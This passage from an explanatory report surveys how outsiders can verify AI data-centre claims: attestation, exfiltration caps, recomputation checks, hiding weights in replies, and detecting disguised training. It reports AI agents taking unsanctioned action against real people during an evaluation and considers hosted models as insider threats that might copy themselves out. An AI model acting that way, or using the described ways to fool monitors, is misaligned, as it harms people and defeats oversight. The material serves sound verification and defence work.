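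Attestation assumes that the components it relies on are intact, and vetting suppliers and firmware supports that assumption. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks. Under the SL5 draft, buyers should inspect critical components, including by X-ray and electrical tests, and test a sample of AI chips to confirm that their security features work, such as the rejection of unsigned code.

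Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects a whole production batch than at finding a few altered chips. If someone has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a buyer who examines 100 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of them. The buyer would have to examine roughly 2,600 to raise that to 95 per cent. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, the test might not reveal a hidden change made at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues note that a backdoor installed during manufacturing can bypass all the other protections.

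Software suppliers can introduce the same problem without altering a chip. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that used a malicious component to target PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. If an auditor had already approved software containing that component, attestation would not have exposed it.

### The management network and the way out

Administrators usually manage servers remotely through a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on the motherboard that can switch the machine on and off, change its start-up settings and install firmware. These controllers have their own network, and a person who takes it over could reach many servers at once. Isolating that network supports integrity by limiting who can make such changes. The isolation fails if an intruder steals an administrator's password or exploits a flaw in the controllers, and it offers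 no protection against the operator's own administrators. Attestation can detect altered firmware, but only on the components it measures.

Limits on outgoing data support confinement. In the SL5 draft, the weights stay in an isolated part of the network, and hardware caps how fast data can leave it. The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave, while the same link could carry some 30,000 tokens of ordinary text a second. A thief who quantised the weights to a quarter of their size would need about 23 days, so the operator still has to watch for slow leaks.

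The method works only when the weights are much larger than the legitimate outputs, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. It would do almost nothing to protect the privacy of the hospital's patients, because a two-kilobyte medical note would pass through the same link in 16 milliseconds. The cap also covers only the network, and the draft allows larger transfers on encrypted disks, which need their own custody rules.

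### Logs that an outsider can check

Logs connect all these controls, and they mainly support claims about process. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on snapshots, which are not enough for AI systems because they change so often. They recommend continuous, automatic records, including records of who had access to data and models.

An operator can make such a log hard to rewrite by regularly giving the auditor its hash, which at 32 bytes would fit easily within the tightest data limit. But hashing can't reveal an event the operator never recorded, so the auditor also has to compare records from different sources. If a server restarted at 3:14 in the morning, the door log and the camera should show the same people in the room, and a repair order should explain the visit. Aarne's proposal to link chip attestation with cameras and access controls would make these comparisons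 possible. The operator would then have to falsify several records consistently, which is harder than deleting one line but still possible if it controls every device that produces them.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed a scale for how well a developer protects its weights from theft. Each security level (SL) on the scale corresponds to the attackers that a system should be able to withstand. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the proposal, reports in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the team identified 38 routes of attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each.

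| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

For SL5, the top security level, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of the public state of the art. Their draft, version 0.1, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs. For example, it calls for AI chips that protect their own memory without relying on the CPU. Current NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU for this,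 which matters because TEE.fail compromised the GPU's protection with keys taken from the CPU.

A security level describes a goal, so a company can announce "SL3" without having satisfied any outside examiner. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same approach to research secrets. It calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it describes the protection needed against a given attacker. Standards that an examiner could apply are being developed. The NIST (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data centre security.

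The hospital could not use an SL5 facility even if one existed. The SL5 draft forbids any connection to outside networks because its main purpose is to protect models that a company uses internally for AI research. A chatbot that serves customers needs an outside connection, so its provider would have to settle for a lower security level or keep a separate system for public use.

### What the usual certificates attest

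A provider today is more likely to show the hospital a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls, measured against criteria for security. The company can choose to add criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The company decides which systems the report covers, so the hospital should check that its chatbot is among them.

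ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies an organisation by checking that, within a stated scope, the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews whether the controls work. Two certified companies can have different controls because they face, or think they face, different risks.

Organisations select controls from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue, and an assessor can check the selection. Many entries contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. The entry on dual authorisation, for example, lets each organisation define which actions need two people. One company might require two people for copying model weights and another only for deleting backups, and both could say they had implemented the control.

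All three can provide evidence that an organisation takes security seriously and, after proper testing, that particular controls worked. None of them requires an assessor to record the hash of a model's weights or check which model answered a customer. They support integrity indirectly, by making unauthorised changes less likely.

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared these and other common standards with the needs of data centres that train leading models. It considered only centres with a single owner and a single tenant, and left inference for later work. Its main conclusion was that the standards remain useful but were not designed for AI training. It identified six gaps:

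- Traffic: most data in a training cluster moves between machines inside it, where controls designed to inspect traffic at the perimeter are of little use.
- Management systems: one compromise can spread across the whole cluster.
- Hardware and suppliers: more devices and firmware need to be trustworthy, but buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make them.
- Checkpoints: these saved copies of a model allow training to resume after a failure, but a thief can also carry one away, and existing standards do not cover their protection sufficiently.
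- Detection and response: some monitoring tools can't keep up with the volume of data, and stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time.
- Physical security: standards outside classified settings rarely include adequate protection against eavesdropping on the signals that equipment emits.

The foundation recommends overlays, supplements that adapt an existing catalogue of security controls to a particular setting. An operator would start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where the AI hardware and management networks need different controls. It would also protect checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system, put the management network in its most protected tier, and prepare responses to incidents such as weight theft or sabotage of training. The SL5 draft is already an overlay on SP 800-53.

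This was a survey of standards, so it does not show how well any company protects its data centres. Several of the gaps probably apply to inference as well, since a chatbot's servers also have management controllers and come from the same few suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson's later NIST draft does cover inference, and they agree that established standards for AI data centres are lacking. But the draft leaves the building, site perimeter and staff to a separate project. The Security Industry Association (2026) published general principles for data centre security in July and plans to develop detailed physical practices from them.

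### What isolation now has to withstand

The attackers are improving faster than the standards. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the first success by any model on its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers had not planted any route for the models to find.

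The simulated company kept its office, management and research systems in separate domains, encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and gave administrators a dedicated workstation. The models started with a connection to the network but no account in its domains, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

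The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not yet risen to match officials' warnings over the summer.

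Still, the result makes it hard to accept software-enforced separation between networks as sufficient evidence of confinement or integrity on its own. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the separation has survived an attack by a current model, with defenders present, and how recently. The test did not include a hardware limit on outgoing data or a network with no outside connection, so it gives no reason to doubt those measures and, if anything, makes them more valuable.

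The attacker may also be the model that the facility hosts. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine tests. It has since changed the security of its evaluations. Guo and Tomlinson now count AI agents among a data centre's insiders. Thiergart and colleagues do too, but their draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. They expect defences against states to provide much of the protection needed.

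### Secure from others, safe for users

Some of these controls make a model safer as well as more secure. Protecting the weights from theft keeps thieves from removing the model's safeguards and using it for attacks, and a cap on outgoing data makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. But these controls wouldn't stop the model from recommending a dangerous dose to the hospital's doctors, because the recommendation takes up only a few bytes, looks like any other reply, and goes through a channel that the facility is designed to leave open.

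Strict security can also hinder safety testing. Under the SL5 draft, an outside evaluator without the highest clearance would need a constant escort in the protected rooms. All code with direct access to the weights would need to be tested and signed first, which would rule out the improvised experiments that often follow a surprising result. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning from its replies before they leave the protected area. A safety monitor outside that area would then not see text that might show why the model gave a dangerous answer.

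## Checking a model's outputs by running them again

Attestation relies on a chip that the provider may hold and on guards who may work for the provider. A verifier can avoid relying on the chip or its guards by repeating the computation. The provider records every request, the settings it used, the random seed and the reply. The verifier picks some of these records, runs the declared model on the same inputs on a machine it trusts, and checks whether the results match the recorded replies.

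The provider must not be able to change a record after learning that the verifier has picked it. Otherwise it could run the audited model only on those requests. Committing to the records in advance prevents this, for instance through a gateway that hashes all traffic leaving the data centre. The trusted machine also needs the weights. Anyone can download an open model, but the hospital's provider probably keeps its weights secret, so the check would have to happen at an auditor's facility or another site that both sides accept. The sampled records would contain patient notes, so the hospital would have to agree as well.

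### Why honest machines disagree

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Most modern serving software then adds random noise to the scores, picks the token with the highest total, and repeats the process for the next token. A formula generates the noise from a number called the seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. Even with the same seed, a second run often gives a different reply.

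Running a model again on the same input can give a different output because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for every token, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic) and the batch (the other requests the server is handling at the same time). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one input, run 1,000 times with the random noise switched off, produced 80 different replies.

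Most rounding differences have no effect. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text, so comparing whole replies is a poor test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial hosts of two open models, again without random noise, and found that the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies.

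### Comparing one token at a time

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", avoids this problem by checking the recorded reply instead of generating a new one. The verifier feeds the whole reply through the model in one pass and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the recorded text before it. An early difference therefore doesn't spoil the later comparisons. A single pass is also three to five times as efficient as generating text, so rechecking 1 per cent of replies would add roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to computing costs.

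Each token gets a score. If ℓ is a token's logit, g its noise and T the temperature (the setting that controls how much the noise counts), the token's total is ℓ + T·g, and

score = (highest total of any token) − (total of the recorded token)

The score is zero when the verifier's choice and the recorded token agree. Suppose the recorded reply tells a patient to take a tablet "twice" a day, and the verifier's totals are 14.32 for "once" and 14.30 for "twice". The score is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "twice" were 11.12, the score would be 3.2, which rounding would be unlikely to explain.

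In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues found that about 99 per cent of tokens matched exactly and about one in 1,000 scored above 0.12. When they quantised the weights from 16 bits each to 4, about 92 per cent of tokens still matched, but roughly one in 100 scored above 1. Because most of the quantised model's tokens still match, a verifier has to average the scores of many tokens to distinguish it from the original.

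The verifier sets the tolerance by running the declared model on trusted hardware, ideally on several types of GPU, and recording how large the average score gets when nobody is cheating. It then flags only averages above that range. Somebody has to decide which setups count as honest. For one model, a popular alternative serving program deviated about as much as a copy with a compressed cache, and Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main tolerance. A host that used it in good faith could have failed the check, but including the program would have made it easier for a host to compress the cache unnoticed.

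### What the check catches

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens, and introduced one fault at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. The values measure how well the check separates faulty batches of tokens from honest ones at a false alarm rate of at most 1 per cent. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and compressing it saves memory.

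| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, averages over all false alarm rates, including ones that no verifier would accept. Under the stricter measure, the check needs between 300 and 1,000 tokens, which is only a few chatbot replies. This version of the check did not detect the small change in temperature at all. When the verifier used the same type of GPU and software as the provider, the tolerance could be much narrower, and the change became detectable within a few thousand tokens.

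Averaging also hides rare faults. In another test, the serving software ignored the model's probabilities on 1 per cent of tokens and picked at random between the two most likely tokens. The average score did not reveal this on the 30-billion-parameter model, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme scores detected it with 10,000 tokens. A verifier should therefore calculate several statistics from the same scores.

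A second method needs far fewer tokens but more help from the provider. For each token it processes, the model produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The provider and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which compresses them to between 1 and 64 numbers while roughly preserving the distance between the two sets. The provider sends its compressed numbers as a fingerprint, and the verifier measures their distance from its own. On the same strict measure, this method reached 0.99 for 4-bit weights with 2 tokens and above 0.99 for the 8-bit cache with 16. Faking a fingerprint would require running the correct model, so a provider would save no money by doing it. But the fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when the stakes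 are high.

They also tried the token check on five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Two companies' scores were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of those were using an older version of the template that formats conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that a service differs from the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause.

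Those requests had the random noise switched off, so the companies did not need to share a seed. A dishonest host could serve the genuine model for such requests and a cheaper one for everything else. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to reveal its sampling method and let others set or see the seed. The experiments also did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up replies by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

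### How many replies to check

Suppose a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. One check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks. Since 0.999 to the power of 3,200 is about 0.04, the verifier has about a 96 per cent chance of catching the provider. That chance is nearly the same whether there are a million records or a billion. Rarer cheating is much harder to find. If only one record in 10,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 27 per cent chance of catching the provider, and the verifier would need about 32,000 to get back to 96 per cent. If the provider falsified only one reply to a doctor, the checks would almost certainly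 miss it.

The formula holds only if checks detect every false record they examine and never flag a genuine one. A DiFR check on one short reply isn't that reliable. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per reply, 3,200 checks on the provider in the example would turn up about three false records and 32 false alarms. Pooling the scores of many replies solves the problem when a provider quantises everything to save money, because every reply adds evidence. It doesn't help much when a provider falsifies only a few replies. Finding those requires a more reliable test of each reply, such as activation fingerprints or an exact rerun.

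### Stealing a model through its replies

Recomputation can also support a claim that a model's weights are confined to the data centre. An attacker who controls the server running the model could encode the weights in the wording of ordinary replies, which the data centre has to send to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check against this. A server at the edge of the network logs every request, reply and seed. An isolated verification server reruns a random sample of the requests with a trusted copy of the model, and the security team investigates large differences from the logged replies. The attacker then has to risk detection or hide the data within the differences that the check tolerates.

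The size of the vocabulary limits how much information those differences can carry. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a freely chosen token carries at most log₂(128,000) bits, or about 17. If the verifier lets five unexplained tokens pass in a 500-token reply, the reply can carry about 85 bits, enough for about ten characters of text. Where the verifier would accept either of two tokens, the choice carries 1 bit, and where it would accept only one, the thief can't hide anything. In the experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable token at only about 2 per cent of positions. If each of those positions allowed two tokens, the thief could hide about 2 bits in 100 tokens, compared with about 1,700 if nobody checked.

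About one in 1,000 honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B got the worst possible rating, so a check that treated every such token as theft would cause constant false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues therefore look at the logits before any noise is added. They call a token that the seed can't explain suspicious if it is among the model's highest-ranked tokens, and dangerous if it isn't. With a cut-off at the top eight, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

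The researchers tested the scheme on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, a thief who stayed within the tolerance could send less than 0.5 per cent of the information that unchecked replies could carry. A theft that would have taken a day would therefore take more than 200 days, and by then the company may have found the intruder or replaced the model. The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1 per cent for this result, but its introduction gives 0.01 per cent. If these are rates per token, checking a billion tokens would produce up to 10 million false alarms at the first rate and about 100,000 at the second.

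The limit holds only if the log is complete and the thief cannot choose the seeds, predict which replies the verifier will sample, or use another channel, such as the timing of messages. The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so it needs its own protection.

Even when all this holds, a 200-fold delay may not be enough for a very large operator. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bits per token and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The hidden channel could then carry 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a terabyte of weights in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the thief controls every reply. A cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, would slow the theft greatly. At 0.1 bits per token, sending the terabyte through the one-megabit link described earlier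 would take about 85 years instead of 93 days.

Removing the rounding differences would shrink the hidden channel further. Cankaya and colleagues say that inference is often exactly repeatable if the hardware, kernels and batch stay the same. They report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released kernels that give the same result whatever else is in the batch, apparently with little loss of speed, and has used them for a leading model. If the provider also logged its kernel versions and how it split the work between GPUs, a verifier with identical hardware could demand an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary, because real services mix several types of GPU and software. A government could require identical hardware as part of an agreement, but a hospital choosing between commercial providers probably couldn't.

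### What users can test from text alone

Without the weights, the hospital can only send prompts and study the replies. Cai and colleagues found that most such tests fail to detect when a provider has secretly replaced the original model with a cheaper, quantised copy.

The first test used classifiers trained to recognise a model by its writing style. Earlier research had reported about 98 per cent accuracy at telling different models apart, and around 80 per cent for larger and smaller models from the same family. When the classifiers had to tell a model from its quantised version, accuracy fell to between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. This is compatible with AgentProv's success at catching substitutions, because two different models usually differ far more than a model and its quantised version.

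Asking the models to identify themselves did not help either. Their answers usually gave the correct family and developer, but gave correct details about size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time. Standard benchmarks were hardly more useful. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit version 77.8. A customer would have to repeat the test many times to be sure of such a small gap, and the provider could blame it on a different temperature setting.

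A more careful approach compares the distribution of many replies with that of replies from a trusted copy. For smaller models, this test detected quantisation less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better on a larger model, but became ineffective when the provider mixed genuine and substituted replies. When one reply in five came from the quantised version, the test raised an alarm about 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would for an honest provider. Differences in serving software could also make an honest provider fail the test.

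The strongest software test in the study used log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token. They are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the customer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the provider has to publish the log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not publish them, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service.

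Later work relies on the provider's cooperation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a secret mark in the reasoning summaries that some services show beside their answers. During setup, an auditor secretly assigns about 30 per cent of the vocabulary to each approved model and trains a small adapter that makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries. Afterwards, the auditor needs only a summary's text and the secret key to count how often the assigned tokens occur.

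In tests on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method caught an average of 97.5 to 100 per cent of substitutions, depending on the subject, at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. It also flagged more than 90 per cent of summaries from quantised copies of three of the models, but as few as 4 per cent of those from 8-bit copies of the smallest. The method was much weaker against cheats who tried to evade detection. Rewriting the summaries reduced detection of substituted models to 79 per cent on average and 57 per cent in the worst case, and attempts to forge the mark succeeded up to 63 per cent of the time.

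Zhang and colleagues also state that the mark verifies the summary but not the answer beside it, which a provider could generate separately. The hospital's doctors act on the dose in the answer, so a genuine summary would give them little assurance unless something else linked it to the answer.

### Proof without a second run

A zero-knowledge proof would suit the hospital better if the provider could generate one quickly enough. The provider publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For each reply, it generates a proof that those weights, applied to the request, produced that output. The hospital can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the provider's chips. An auditor would still have to confirm that the commitment was made from the audited model's weights.

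Commercial services have not adopted these proofs because they take too much computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. A 2024 system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to generate the commitment. If every token needs its own proof, the 2024 system would take more than 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply.

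These figures are one to two years old. Newer systems may be much faster, and they would need to be for proofs to be practical. At the 2025 speed, proving the 3,200 sampled replies from the earlier example, at 500 tokens each, would take about 134 years of machine time, and leading models have far more than 7 billion parameters. Recomputation takes much less computation, but it requires a trusted machine that holds the weights.

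### When the right model gives the wrong answer

If the audited model recommends ten times the correct dose, its reply still passes when the verifier reruns the request and every token matches. A zero-knowledge proof of that reply would also be valid, because it shows that the declared weights produced the output, not that the output was safe.

Recomputation can still expose harm caused by the serving software. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. Rerunning a sample of replies could have revealed the bug much sooner. If a reply recommending a dangerous dose passes the same check, investigators can stop looking for a substituted model or a serving fault and examine the audited model and the instructions it received.

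## Showing that no other workload ran

Recomputation can confirm that a recorded reply came from the declared model, but it can't find a job that nobody recorded. Suppose the hospital's provider has matching attestation reports, and every sampled reply follows from the audited weights. The provider could still be running an unfiltered copy of the model on other servers, or training a successor that no auditor has seen. Everything it said about the audited model would still be true. Checking more replies wouldn't help, because an undeclared job leaves no record to sample.

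Showing that no other workload ran matters most when a claim covers everything an operator does, such as "we train no models above the legal limit". A single undeclared training run above the limit makes that claim false, even if the evidence about the declared runs is excellent.

### Accounting for the computing

Compute accounting starts with how much work the chips in a building could have done. The verifier then subtracts the work done by jobs that the operator declared and the verifier has checked. Anything left over was either idle capacity or an undeclared job.

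Take a cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Real jobs achieve only part of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 30-day month gives

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^25 operations

If the verifier can establish that total only to within 5 per cent, about 5 × 10^23 operations remain unexplained. This is a twentieth of the 10^25 training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

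A gap of 5 × 10^23 operations is still enough for a useful model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so an operator could train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens. That model would probably fall well short of today's leading models. An operator that already had a strong model could do more with the same computing. It could continue training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, far more than it would need to remove the model's safeguards. Or it could run that model, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and generate some 7 billion replies of 500 tokens each. The gap also becomes more useful over time as algorithms become more efficient. Ansari lists these efficiency improvements among the main threats to any rule based on computing.

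Even 5 per cent is optimistic, because a legitimate job might run at 35 or 45 per cent utilisation for ordinary engineering reasons. An error of five percentage points in utilisation leaves 1.3 × 10^24 operations unexplained. Meters inside the chips could count operations directly, but they still need years of development.

None of this would reveal a second program reading the hospital's patient notes. An 8-billion-parameter model could read a million notes of 500 tokens each with about 8 × 10^18 operations. One chip could do that in under six hours, and the job would make up less than a millionth of the month's total. Accounting is useful against large hidden jobs but not small ones like this, so the hospital has to rely on controls over its own servers and over the data that leaves them.

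To narrow the gap, researchers have tried several kinds of sensor.

| Sensor | Where it goes | What it measures | What the verifier tries to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter | On the supply to a chip or a building | Energy used, and its pattern over time | How much computing ran, or whether it was training |
| Built-in counters | Inside each GPU | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | What kind of job ran |
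| Current probe | Around a GPU's supply cable | Rapid changes in current | What kind of job ran, or whether it matches the declaration |
| Timed puzzles | On the GPU itself | How long the GPU takes to answer | Whether the GPU or its memory is busy |
| Network gateway | Where traffic enters and leaves the building | Hashes of the traffic | Whether results of an undeclared job could have left |

### How much work an energy reading can hide

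Every operation uses energy, so a meter outside the operator's control looks like a natural way to check the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter would leave possible. The meter gives a single total, which combines the declared work, any hidden work and overheads such as idle power. The verifier has no reason for alarm as long as an honest job could have used that much energy. This gives a limit:

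hidden operations ≤ (most energy an honest job might have used − energy the declared job and overheads really used) ÷ (lowest energy cost of a hidden operation)

The difference in the brackets is large because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an NVIDIA A100, an older data centre GPU. Even when the verifier has confirmed the number format, the energy per operation can vary by a factor of two.

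Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared job leaves free, so a fully occupied chip has no room for it. A mostly idle chip has room, but runs little declared work that could disguise it. The most work can be hidden when declared utilisation is 42 per cent, very close to the figure in the example. The table gives the limits as shares of the chip's peak capacity and applies them to the 10,000-chip cluster.

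| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, as a share of peak capacity | Equivalent for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 operations |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles the AI workloads in the tests | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Also that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

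The share can exceed 1 because chips perform some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. These figures are upper limits that real schedules may never reach. But in tests on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of peak capacity without exceeding the energy of an honest run. In the example cluster, that share would be about 10^25 operations, as much as the month's declared work.

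The last column only scales up measurements from single chips. Kimpson and colleagues offer no limit for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to spread work among chips. The limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34 only if the chip's clock speed is known, and no current method can establish that from outside. Otherwise it stays near 1. Even with every favourable assumption, the hidden work could be three times the 5 per cent gap. An energy meter can therefore support other evidence, but can't account for all the computation on its own.

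### Recognising training

Many proposed rules restrict training but not ordinary use. If a verifier can recognise what kind of work ran, it may not need to know how much ran to enforce these rules.

When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested software that identifies AI training on clusters where people were trying to hide it. Ansari cites older work by Heim and colleagues in which such software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. It used readings such as power, network traffic and memory use from a research computing cluster whose users were not trying to hide anything.

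Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models and recorded nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then designed ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier averaged 92 per cent accuracy on families of disguise it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest families, whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised jobs that used several GPUs were much easier to catch, at 99.6 per cent or better, which is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs.

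The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the short recordings that contained no training. In a building with 10,000 GPUs serving chatbots, that rate would produce around 300 false flags at any moment. A verifier could raise the threshold for flagging, but would then miss more training.

The more basic problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the counters and signs the readings, and current chips don't do this.

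A sensor that belongs to the verifier avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

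Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of training disguised using four strategies. They left each strategy in turn out of the classifier's training, then tested the classifier on it. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the disguised runs for three of the strategies, and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with that strategy in mind, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle a new disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

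### One meter for a whole building

Fitting and guarding a probe on every GPU in a large data centre would take a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) examined whether a single meter on the building's power supply would be enough.

When many chips train a model together, they all calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle. The verifier has to decide whether the facility is running the inference it declared or a large training run has taken its place. In either case, some smaller training jobs run in the background.

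The beat drifts when a component slows down or overheats, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. Then it finds the path from frame to frame with the highest score:

score = (average prominence of the frequencies on the path) − (penalty for jumping between frequencies)

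A real beat drifts slowly, so a path that follows it incurs only a small penalty. Random noise produces bright spots at scattered frequencies, and a path that connects them incurs a large penalty. The verifier raises an alarm if the best score exceeds a threshold that only 1 per cent of honest recordings reach.

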